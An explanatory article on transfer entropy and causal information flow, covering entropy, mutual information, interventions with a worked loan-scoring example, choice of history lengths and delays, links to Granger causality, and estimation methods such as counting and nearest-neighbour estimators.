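# Transfer entropy and Ay–Polani information flow: measuring how inputs drive outputs

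## What it means for an input to drive an output

Transfer entropy and information flow both measure, in bits, how strongly one variable drives another. They can be applied to systems as different as brain regions, signalling networks in cells, and the parts of a trained neural network. Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) for systems recorded over time. Ay and Polani proposed information flow in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006) because they judged that existing measures, including transfer entropy, were fundamentally measures of correlation, and two parts of a system may share information that never passed between them. The two measures can give completely different results for the same system because each uses a different meaning of "drive".

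According to MPA's *Equifax is now using postcodes in its credit rating decisions*, Australia's largest credit rating agency began applying postcode data to applications, and banks use its scores to decide on home loans. Suppose that a bank's model for scoring loan applications has inputs that include the applicant's income and postcode, which are correlated because richer people cluster in certain districts. The model approves every applicant with a high income, rejects everyone else and doesn't use the postcode. Someone who sees only postcodes and decisions will still find that the postcode predicts the decision well. Yet an applicant who changed only the postcode on the form would get the same decision.

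Saying that an input drives an output can be a predictive claim, that knowing the input helps to predict the output, or a causal claim, that changing the input would change the output. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, complain that the literature on information transfer confuses the two. They use transfer entropy for the predictive claim, because it measures how much the source's past improves a prediction of the target's next state beyond what the target's own past already gives. They use information flow for the causal claim, because it measures how much the target depends on the source when someone sets the source from outside.

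### Uncertainty and information in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. More generally, someone who learns that an event of probability p has happened gains log₂(1/p) bits: 1 bit for a coin that lands heads, 3 bits for one particular outcome out of eight equally likely ones, nothing for an event that was certain. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, traces the logarithm to a few plain requirements, among them that the information from two independent events should add up. The entropy of a variable X is the average of this quantity over its values:

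H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits, because most tosses are unsurprising. Entropy is also the average number of binary digits per observation that the best possible code uses, which is the interpretation Schreiber gives.

Now put numbers on the loan model. Half of the applicants have a high income and half a low one. Of the high earners 90% live in the north of the city, and of the low earners 90% live in the south. The model approves half of all applicants, so the decision has an entropy of 1 bit. Among applicants from the north the approval rate is 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the south, with a rate of 10%, leaves the same. Learning the postcode therefore removes 0.53 bits on average. This reduction is the mutual information:

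I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after observing X. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Between income and decision it is the full 1 bit, because income determines the decision.

Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who knew a third variable, Z, beforehand:

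I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Someone who knows the applicant's income learns nothing more about the decision from the postcode, so I(postcode; decision | income) is 0. Knowing only the postcode leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the decision, and income removes all of it, so I(income; decision | postcode) is 0.47 bits.

Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions P and Q over the same values:

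D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

Relative entropy, D(P‖Q), is the number of extra bits per observation that a code needs if its designer assumed Q but the true distribution is P. Let P be the decisions in the north (90% approved, 10% rejected) and Q the decisions in the whole city (50% each). Then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits. Exchanging P and Q gives 0.74 bits, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The value 0.53 appears again here because mutual information is itself a relative entropy, between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if the variables were independent. Transfer entropy and information flow have the same form but differ in which distributions they compare.

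Strong associations between A and B and between B and C are poor evidence that A predicts C. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a bank that serves four zip codes, two predominantly white and two predominantly black. If the bank lends only in one white area and one black area, zip code predicts race and determines the bank's decision, but race does not predict the decision.

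### Causal networks and interventions

None of the quantities so far refers to what would happen if someone changed an input. For that one needs a causal network: a directed graph without cycles, whose arrows run from direct causes (the "parents") to their effects, together with a probability rule for each variable given its parents. The joint distribution of all the variables is the product of these rules,

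p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ⱼ p(xⱼ | paⱼ)

where paⱼ stands for the values of the parents of Xⱼ. In the loan case, let family wealth W influence both income M and postcode C, and let M and C be the inputs that produce the decision Y. Then

p(w, m, c, y) = p(w) p(m|w) p(c|w) p(y|m,c)

The notation do(x), due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets X to the value x from outside. The intervention cuts every arrow into X, which deletes the rule for X from the product and leaves all the other rules as they were. Setting the postcode gives

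p(w, m, y | do(c)) = p(w) p(m|w) p(y|m,c)

Conditioning on an observed value C = c, by contrast, changes nothing in the system and only selects the cases with that value. In the example, p(approve | north) is 0.9 because most northern applicants earn well. But p(approve | do(north)) is 0.5, because rewriting the postcode on every form still leaves half of the applicants with a high income. Setting every postcode to the south also gives 0.5, so the postcode has no effect on approval.

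Wealth is a confounder here, a common cause of the postcode and (through income) the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an everyday example. People who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache, but the association vanishes among people who drank the same amount the night before. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) point out in *Quantifying Causal Influences* that, in general, p(y|do(x)) equals p(y|x) only if the dependence comes from the influence of X on Y, with no confounding common cause.

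Confounding can even reverse the sign of an effect. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, work through a constructed study of 700 patients, half of whom chose to take a drug. Of those who took it 78% recovered, against 83% of those who did not. Yet men did better with the drug (93% against 87%), and so did women (73% against 69%). Women recovered less often whatever they did, and they made up 263 of the 350 drug takers. The graph has arrows from gender to drug, from gender to recovery and from drug to recovery. Cutting the arrow into the drug yields the adjustment formula:

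p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z)

The formula weights each gender by its share of all patients, 51% men and 49% women, instead of its share among those who took the drug. The book's chapter *The Effects of Interventions* calculates that the recovery rate would be 0.832 if everyone took the drug and 0.782 if no one did. In the raw comparison, the drug appeared to lower the recovery rate by about the same margin.

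This calculation can't be justified from the counts alone. Pearl and colleagues reuse the same figures with the two treatment columns exchanged and with blood pressure after treatment in place of gender. Now the drug takers recover more often overall but less often within each blood-pressure group, and the overall comparison is the correct one, because lowering blood pressure is one of the ways the drug works. Whether to adjust depends on the direction of an arrow, which has to come from knowledge about the patients.

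For a model such as the bank's, part of that knowledge is already available. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate a person's real feature from the number that enters the algorithm. These numbers cause the output by construction, so an analyst can work out the effect of setting one without knowing how income and postcode influence each other in the world. This answers a narrower question, about the effect of the algorithm's inputs rather than of the real features. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) describes redlining, in which lenders left race out of the decision but used the zip code, which in a segregated city is closely tied to race. Race affected the outcome even though it was not an input that anyone could change.

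Machine-learning researchers tend to call all of these "importance". Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort the methods by what zero importance would mean. It could mean that the feature has no mutual information with the outcome, or none once the other features are known. It could also mean no loss of predictive accuracy, a prediction function that ignores the feature, or no change under intervention. These definitions agree under some conditions but not others. They disagree in the loan model, especially if one adds a second city where postcode and income always match.

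| | Postcode, 90% match | Income, 90% match | Postcode, perfect match | Income, perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the decision | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Conditional mutual information, given the other input | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Approval rate after setting the input to north or high | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Approval rate after setting the input to south or low | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

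In the city with the perfect match, interventions can distinguish the two inputs, but records of past applications cannot. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use the same structure to criticize one way of computing Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the expected output, averaged over all orders of adding the features. If the expectation conditions on the features already added, the irrelevant input scores 1/4 for an approved applicant (with approval coded as 1 and rejection as 0). If the expectation treats those features as set from outside, the input scores 0, as it should, because the function ignores it.

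The lower half of the table does require knowing what the model does with a high earner from the south, a combination that never occurs in the record. Even someone who knows the whole graph cannot learn the rule for such a combination from observation, as Janzing and colleagues remark in the 2013 paper. An analyst who has the model can run it on the missing combination, but the equivalent experiment is often impossible with a patient, an economy or a finished log file.

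### Direction and delay

Mutual information has no direction. It equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair, and this expression stays the same when X and Y change places. The postcode and the decision each carry 0.53 bits about the other, even though the bank's decision came later and could not have affected where the applicant lived. Conditional entropy doesn't show the direction of influence either, although H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) can differ. Schreiber notes that their difference is always H(X) − H(Y), so it reflects only how variable each quantity is on its own. In a city with eight equally common postcodes, for example, the postcode would have 3 bits of entropy and the decision at most 1, so more uncertainty would remain about the postcode given the decision than about the decision given the postcode.

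Causes come before their effects, so an obvious fix is to compare the source now with the target one step later, using the delayed mutual information I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁). Schreiber calls the delay a "somewhat arbitrary" improvement, but objects that it does not distinguish an exchange of information from a common input or a common history. If someone flips a fair coin every month, and X copies the result after one month and Y after two, then X predicts next month's Y perfectly. The delayed mutual information is 1 bit, but setting X by hand would not change Y. A common history can mislead in the same way. If X runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and Y runs 1, 0, 1, 0, each by inverting its own last value, the delayed mutual information is 1 bit in both directions, even though neither series affects the other.

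Schreiber encountered the second problem in a simulated chain of chaotic maps in which influence could travel only one way. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps, and the mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit even though they neither produced nor exchanged any information. The problem also appeared in recordings from a sleeping patient with apnoea, where the mutual information between heart rate and breath rate at a delay of half a second was almost the same in both directions.

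Conditioning on the target's own past removes the apparent influence in the alternating series example, because that past already predicts everything the other series could. The coin example is harder because an analyst can condition on a common input only if someone recorded it. Schreiber acknowledges that the patient's heart and breathing may both have been responding to an external trigger.

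## How to compute transfer entropy

To remove the common history that distorts delayed mutual information, Schreiber starts from transition probabilities, the probabilities of the target's next state given the states it has just been in. If the source has no influence on these transitions, adding its past to the condition changes nothing:

p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) = p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾)

Here yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the target's last k states, from yₜ back to yₜ₋ₖ₊₁, and xₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the source's last l states, where k and l are the history lengths. Transfer entropy is the relative entropy between the two sides of the equation, so it measures how far the equation is from holding. Schreiber also considered how far the joint transitions of both series depart from independence, but that quantity stays the same when the source and target are swapped.

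### The definition in three forms

Written out as an average log ratio, the transfer entropy from X to Y is

T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₜ₊₁, yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

The denominator is the probability of the target's next state given only the target's past. The numerator is the probability of that state given the pasts of both the target and the source. The sum runs over every combination of next state and histories, and the factor in front of the logarithm weights each combination by how often it occurs. The result is the average number of extra bits per step needed to encode the target if the code ignores the source.

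The same quantity is a difference of two entropies:

T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾)

The first term is the uncertainty about the target's next state that its own past leaves, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the source's past is known too. By the definition of conditional mutual information, this difference is

T(X→Y) = I(Yₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)

For series with few possible states, one can compute transfer entropy by counting how often each combination of next state, target history and source history occurs, then converting the counts into the probabilities in the formula. The entropy form is usually the easiest to work out by hand.

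### Three worked examples

Suppose the source is a series of fair coin flips, and the target copies each flip one step later, with errors in 10% of the steps. The target's past does not help predict its next state, which depends on a fresh flip, so H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) is 1 bit. Also knowing that flip makes the next state predictable with 90% certainty and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The transfer entropy from source to target is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In the other direction it is 0, because the next flip has 1 bit of entropy even given all earlier flips and target states.

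Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, give an exact formula for a target that copies the source in a share θ of the steps and tosses its own coin in the rest:

T(X→Y) = ½(1+θ) log₂(1+θ) + ½(1−θ) log₂(1−θ)

An error rate of 10% corresponds to θ = 0.8, because the target flips its own coin on the other 20% of steps and matches the source on half of them. Halving the share of copied steps to θ = 0.4 cuts the transfer entropy by more than three quarters, to 0.12 bits. For weak links, transfer entropy is roughly proportional to θ². *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) reports the same dependence on coupling strength in a chain of random walkers joined by springs, and warns that very weak interactions may be hard to detect with transfer entropy.

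If both series run 0, 1, 0, 1 in step, the delayed mutual information is 1 bit, as it was for the alternating series that ran in opposite phase. But H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) is 0, so the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions. In Schreiber's chain of chaotic maps, the transfer entropy was also 0 in the two-step pattern. Against the direction of influence, it was consistent with zero at every coupling strength.

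In the third example, the target repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 and the source is the same series delayed by one step, so Xₜ = Yₜ₋₁. The whole cycle fits in a small table.

| Yₜ₋₁ | Yₜ | Xₜ | Yₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a target history of length 1, the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of Yₜ, so H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) is 1 bit. Adding Xₜ removes all of this uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is also 1 bit. With a target history of length 2, the transfer entropy is 0 because Yₜ and Yₜ₋₁ together determine the next state. The source never influenced the target, and the shorter history gives 1 bit only because Xₜ is a copy of a target state that this history leaves out.

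Conditioning on the target's past can also raise the measured dependence. Schreiber simulated a second chain, built from a simpler map, and recorded each site as 0 or 1. Weak coupling made the target's next value slightly more likely to be 0 when source and target agreed, and slightly more likely to be 1 when they differed. These shifts cancel exactly when averaged over the target's states, so the delayed mutual information was zero even though each site influenced the next. The transfer entropy was positive because it conditions on the target's current state. For the sleeping patient, the transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a considerable range of resolutions. This agrees with Schreiber's observation that the patient's bursts of breathing seemed to start whenever the heart rate crossed some threshold.

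### Choosing the history lengths

The most common error is using a target history that is too short, as the series 0, 0, 1, 1 illustrates. Information that the target carried forward by itself then counts as transfer from the source. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya, 2008) shows that a history of p − 1 states is always long enough for a series that repeats every p steps. This gives 3 states for the four-step cycle in the example, although 2 are enough.

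Their main test was on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. All the cells update together by a fixed rule, based on their own state and their neighbours' states. In rule 110, one such automaton, small patterns called gliders travel across a repeating background, and researchers had long supposed that they carry information between regions. With k = 1, the only value in Schreiber's paper, transfer entropy could not separate the gliders from the background. From k = 6 on, the gliders stood out. A stationary pattern was still prominent at k = 6 but disappeared at k = 16, because its cells were predictable from a long enough past.

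No finite history is long enough for every system. When cells influence each other, a cell's state can affect a neighbour and, through it, affect the original cell much later, after the first state has dropped out of the history. Lizier and colleagues therefore define the measure in the limit of infinite history length k and treat any finite k as an approximation. In practice, the amount of data limits k, because each binary state added to the history doubles the number of possible histories to count.

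Analysts have several ways of choosing k between these limits. The criterion of Ragwitz and Kantz, described in *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy* (2025), picks the number and spacing of past states that best predict the series itself. Another rule picks the k that maximizes a bias-corrected estimate of active information storage, the mutual information between the target's past and its next state. In theory this quantity never falls as k grows, but the corrected estimate peaks, after which longer histories add more spurious than relevant information. *JIDT* (2014), the paper on a software toolkit for such calculations, applies this rule to Schreiber's heart and breath data and gets k = 2 for both series. In a re-analysis of brain recordings under anaesthesia, *Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects*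 (2016), the Ragwitz criterion gave 15 samples, considerably more than was usual. According to the study, earlier work had often chosen the number ad hoc, which may have distorted its estimates.

A source history that is too short understates the transfer, because it omits source states that would have improved the prediction. Schreiber considered l = k and l = 1 the natural choices and usually preferred l = 1 because it is easier to compute. Using l = 1 is safe only if earlier source states would not improve the prediction further.

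### Choosing the delay

Suppose that the target copies each coin flip without errors, but two steps later instead of one. With l = 1, the transfer entropy is 0, because the latest flip does not affect the target's next state. With l = 2, it is 1 bit. A longer source history can therefore detect a delayed influence, but a delay of thirty steps would require including thirty source states, most of which would be irrelevant.

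The alternative is to use a single source state from further back and to try different delays u. Wibral, Pampu and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays*, show that the details of this shift matter. An earlier formula, which some of them had used themselves, moved the target's past back along with the source's and computed I(Yₜ ; Xₜ₋ᵤ | Yₜ₋ᵤ). As u grows, the target's past in the condition gets older and predicts less. The value can then rise for that reason alone, and its maximum may fall at the wrong delay. Their corrected version moves only the source:

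T(X→Y, u) = I(Yₜ ; Xₜ₋ᵤ | Yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, X and Y stand for full states, with as much history as each series needs. Wibral and colleagues prove that the value is largest when u equals the true delay, even if the target also influences the source. A source state earlier than the one at the true delay can reach the target only through later source states or the target's own past, so it can't be more informative than that one. A later source state has not yet had time to reach the target.

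In *ATEMPO*, Andrews, Kontras and colleagues (2026) instead find the delay from the longer histories. They compute the transfer entropy with l source states and subtract the value with l − 1 to find how much the state l steps back adds to all the more recent ones. For the coin copied two steps late, the difference is 1 at l = 2, the correct delay, and 0 at every other l. They repeat this over a grid of source and target history lengths, because the apparent delay depends on how much of the target's past the calculation conditions on. They applied the method to five weather variables, with up to 336 hours of source history and 24 hours of target history. Delays selected from 300 stations lowered a forecasting model's mean squared error by 7.25% across all 5,672 stations.

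### Choosing what else to condition on

A third variable Z can enter the condition next to the target's own past. The result is the conditional transfer entropy:

T(X→Y | Z) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, Zₜ⁽ᵐ⁾) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾, Zₜ⁽ᵐ⁾)

where m is the history length of Z. Lizier and colleagues call the value apparent when the condition contains only the target's past, and complete when it contains all the target's other causes as well.

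In the example of the monthly coin flip, X copies each flip after one month and Y copies it after two. Y's past contains only older flips, which don't predict its next value, but X already shows that value, so the apparent transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. Conditioning on the coin's last two flips reduces it to 0, which is correct because X doesn't influence Y. Conditioning on only the latest flip leaves it at 1 bit, because Y is about to copy the flip before that one. The history length for a common cause therefore has to be chosen separately, and an analyst who makes it too short may wrongly believe that the confounder has been controlled for.

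Conditioning on Z also removes indirect influence. If X affects Y only through Z, the apparent transfer entropy is positive and the conditional transfer entropy is zero, as Amblard and Michel (2012) point out in their review, *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*. The zero is useful when looking for direct links, but misleading when the question is whether X affects Y at all.

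Conditioning can also raise the value. In the background of another cellular automaton, rule 18, Lizier and colleagues found that at every second step the apparent transfer entropy from a neighbouring cell was 0 and the complete transfer entropy was about 1 bit. At those steps, a cell's next state depends on whether its two neighbours differ, so knowing only one neighbour doesn't help predict it. In rule 54, Lizier and Prokopenko measured an average transfer entropy of 0.080 bits without conditioning on the other neighbour and 0.193 bits with conditioning.

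A source's measured contribution shrinks, however, when the source shares information with the conditioning variables. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, studied linear models, where a source's predictive value can be compared with the strength of the target's response to it. They fitted such models to resting brain scans of ten people, with each brain divided into 80 regions. The predictive measure was 39.4% below the response when they conditioned on the target region alone and 73.0% below it when they conditioned on all the other regions, although the links in the fitted model were the same in both calculations. Regions that fluctuate together add little to predictions already based on the others, so a low complete transfer entropy in such data is weak evidence that a link is weak.

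Trying every set of conditions is not feasible because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of candidates. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019) therefore uses a greedy search that first selects useful states from the target's own past, then adds source states given that selection, and finally prunes those that have become unnecessary. The resulting set is a local optimum and may not be the best one.

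### Transfer entropy at a single time step

Transfer entropy is an average over time, and the quantity inside the average is informative too. Lizier and colleagues call it the local transfer entropy:

t(X→Y, t+1) = log₂ [ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

In the noisy copy example, the denominator is always 0.5. When the target copies correctly, the numerator is 0.9 and the local value is log₂ 1.8 = 0.848 bits. When it makes an error, the numerator is 0.1 and the local value is log₂ 0.2 = −2.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.53 bits, as before.

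A negative local value means that the source was misleading at that step, because knowing it would have lowered the probability an observer gave to what happened next. Noise or another source can cause this. At one cell on the path of a glider in rule 110, the next state had a probability of 0.16 given the cell's past. Adding the right neighbour, which the glider had not reached, lowered the probability to 0.038, for a local value of about −2 bits. With the cell's past and right neighbour already known, adding the left neighbour, which was part of the glider, raised the probability from 0.038 to 1, for a local value of 4.7 bits. Local values can exceed 1 bit even though the average for a cell with two possible states cannot.

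Local values of the complete transfer entropy are never negative in a deterministic system, because conditioning on all the causes makes the numerator of the log ratio 1, and the denominator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. For Gaussian processes, *Local Granger Causality* (2020) shows how to calculate the local values exactly from the coefficients of a fitted linear model.

### How the target's entropy splits up

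The uncertainty about the target's next state divides without remainder into what its own past resolves, what each source resolves in turn, and what stays unpredictable. For two sources X and Z, and leaving out the history lengths,

H(Yₜ₊₁) = I(Yₜ₊₁ ; Yₜ) + T(X→Y) + T(Z→Y | X) + H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ, Zₜ)

Lizier and Prokopenko use this sum for cellular automata, where the last term is zero because the rule is deterministic. The three worked examples have one source each, and their sums break down as follows, in bits.

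| | From the target's own past | Transfer from the source | Unpredictable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips copied with 10% errors, k = 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Both series 0, 1, 0, 1, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target 0, 0, 1, 1, k = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target 0, 0, 1, 1, k = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the longer history moves one bit from the source's column to the target's own past. The table also shows why transfer entropy is always low when the target is almost fully predictable from its own past, regardless of how the source affects it.

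With several sources, the order in which they enter changes their shares but not the total. If X and Z both copy the same coin flip and the target copies that flip too, the source that enters first is assigned 1 bit and the other 0. A ranking of sources based on a single order therefore depends partly on that order.

### Properties and relatives

Transfer entropy is never negative, because it is an average of relative entropies. It is zero exactly when the source's past gives no information about the target's next state beyond what the target's own past gives. This holds for the true probabilities, but estimates from short recordings are often positive by chance even when the true value is zero.

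Transfer entropy is asymmetric, so T(X→Y) and T(Y→X) are separate quantities, and both can be positive at once. Conditional mutual information is symmetric in its first two arguments, but Andrews and colleagues point out that the asymmetry comes from which series supplies the history and which supplies the next state. Barnett and Bossomaier's formula for the binary copy holds even if the source also copies the target, because the formula does not include the strength of the return link.

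Transfer entropy builds on an older idea. In 1956 the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed that one series causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other. He suggested comparing the temperatures in Boston and Albany in both directions, since weather there generally moves from west to east. The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a statistical test, now called Granger causality. The test uses linear regression to predict the target, once from the target's past alone and once from the pasts of both the target and the source, and compares the variances of the prediction errors. Amblard and Michel add that the quantity Schreiber named transfer entropy had appeared earlier under other names, for instance in econometrics in 1987.

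Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the two measures agree when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance σ² is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). For the conditional entropies in the definition of transfer entropy, the variance of the prediction errors takes the place of σ². When one subtracts the two entropies, the constants cancel:

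T(X→Y) = ½ log₂ [ error variance without the source / error variance with the source ]

For Gaussian data, if including the source's past halves the error variance in predicting the target, the transfer entropy is half a bit. The usual Granger measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger error variance to the smaller, which is twice the transfer entropy in nats. An analyst can therefore compute transfer entropy with two linear regressions, and assuming linearity introduces no error.

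For other data the measures can differ. A nonzero Granger causality still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can be nonzero when Granger causality is zero. For example, suppose the target is the square of the source's last value, and the source takes independent values spread evenly around zero. A linear regression finds no relation, although the source determines the target. Barnett and Bossomaier extended the link between the two measures to models other than regressions. Their method fits two models of any suitable kind to the target, one with the source's past and one without it, and compares their average log-likelihood per step, which is the average logarithm of the probability each model gives to the observed value. If the model class contains the true process, the gain in this average from including the source approaches the transfer entropy as the record grows.

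The information theorist James Massey introduced directed information in 1990 for communication channels with feedback, where the output can influence later inputs. For series of length n it is

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σᵢ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

The source's history in this formula includes the present step i, whereas in transfer entropy it stops one step earlier. Amblard and Michel show that directed information equals the sum of the transfer entropies over all steps plus a term for instantaneous exchange, which is the information the two present states share given both pasts. They also show that the total mutual information between two series equals the transfer in both directions plus the instantaneous exchange.

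If the source is a new fair coin flip at each time step and the target copies it within the same step, the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions and the instantaneous exchange is 1 bit per step. Directed information includes that bit in both directions because the exchange term is symmetric. An influence that acts faster than the interval between recordings is counted in this term, so the recordings don't show its direction.

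## How to estimate transfer entropy from recorded data

The worked examples started from known probabilities. With recorded data, an analyst must estimate the probability of each combination of next state, target history and source history from a finite series of observations. The number of combinations grows so fast with the length of the histories that most recordings contain too few examples of each.

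For series with two states, a table of these frequencies has 2¹⁺ᵏ⁺ˡ cells, which is 8 with one past state of each series and 2,048 with five. With k = 16, as for rule 110, and l = 1, the table has 262,144 cells. If the analyst sorts continuous signals into ten levels, the table has 1,000 cells with one past state of each series and ten million with three. Conditioning on ten other two-state series, with one past state of each, multiplies any of these numbers by 1,024.

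### Why small samples give values that are too high

Suppose that the source and the target are unrelated fair coins, and that one target history occurs only twice in the recording. With probability 1/4, the two next states differ and so do the two source states. The source then appears to predict the next state perfectly, so the estimate for this history is 1 bit. Otherwise, the estimate is 0. It therefore averages 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. Transfer entropy computed from counts can't be negative, so no negative estimates offset the positive ones.

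The bias shrinks as the recording grows. For two unrelated two-state series and N observations, it is approximately

2ᵏ (2ˡ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 1,000 observations, this is 0.0014 bits for k = l = 1 and 0.023 bits for k = 5 and l = 1. For k = l = 5 the formula gives 0.72 bits, but this is only a rough guide because the table has twice as many cells as there are observations. The previous section recommended a longer target history to protect against false transfer, but in a short recording it can create false transfer of another kind.

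### Counting frequencies

The simplest estimator is the counting method from the previous section. Splitting each conditional entropy in the definition into two gives four entropies, which the analyst computes from the counts:

T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁, Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) + H(Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) − H(Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(Yₜ₊₁, Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾)

Small samples make each entropy estimate too low on average. The last entropy is underestimated most because it has the most cells, and since it is subtracted, the transfer entropy estimate comes out too high on average. The Miller–Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) to each entropy, where m is the number of cells with at least one observation. For k = l = 1 and a table without empty cells, the four corrections together subtract 1/(N ln 2) from the transfer entropy estimate, which equals the bias in the formula above.

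Counting works well when there are few states and enough data. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) reports 500 simulated runs of a pair of series with unlimited memory and a true transfer entropy of 0.129 bits. As the runs grew from 5,000 to 50,000 steps, the estimates settled close to that value.

Continuous signals are harder because wide levels hide fine differences and narrow ones increase the number of cells. One compromise is to replace the signal with a few symbols, such as one for a rise between successive samples and one for a fall. According to *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (Finnigan, 2026), such symbols make the estimate less variable and less sensitive to noise, but having only a few limits the structure it can detect.

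### Nearest neighbours

The method of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004), usually abbreviated to KSG, needs no levels. It treats each time step as a point whose coordinates are the target's next state, the target's past and the source's past, and it estimates probabilities from the distances between points. For each point, the analyst takes three steps:

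1. Find the distance to the K-th nearest neighbour, where K is a small number such as 4 and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate.
2. Within that distance, count the points with a similar target past (n_past), those that also have a similar next state (n_next), and those with a similar target past and source past (n_source).
3. Compare K/n_source with n_next/n_past.

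The ratio K/n_source is the share of points with a similar next state among those where both pasts are similar. The ratio n_next/n_past is the same share among all points with a similar target past. Suppose K is 4 and 100 points have a similar target past. Of these 100, 20 also have a similar next state and 10 also have a similar source past. A similar next state then follows in 4 of 10 cases (40%) when the source's past is also similar, and in 20 of 100 cases (20%) regardless of the source's past. The base-2 logarithm of 40% divided by 20% is 1 bit.

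The full formula uses the digamma function ψ, which is close to the natural logarithm but allows for the randomness of small counts:

T(X→Y) = ψ(K) + ⟨ψ(n_past + 1) − ψ(n_next + 1) − ψ(n_source + 1)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average over all points, and the result is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The point in the example contributes 0.71 bits. Kraskov and colleagues derived their formula for mutual information, and *Learning non-parametric Markov networks with mutual information* (2017) describes how similar reasoning leads to a conditional version.

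KSG uses one neighbour distance for all the counts around a point, which removes much of the bias. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) points out that the errors would probably not cancel if each entropy were estimated with its own distance. In simulations by Kraskov and colleagues, the estimated mutual information between independent variables was zero apart from statistical fluctuations. The distance also adapts to the data, because neighbours are closer where observations are dense.

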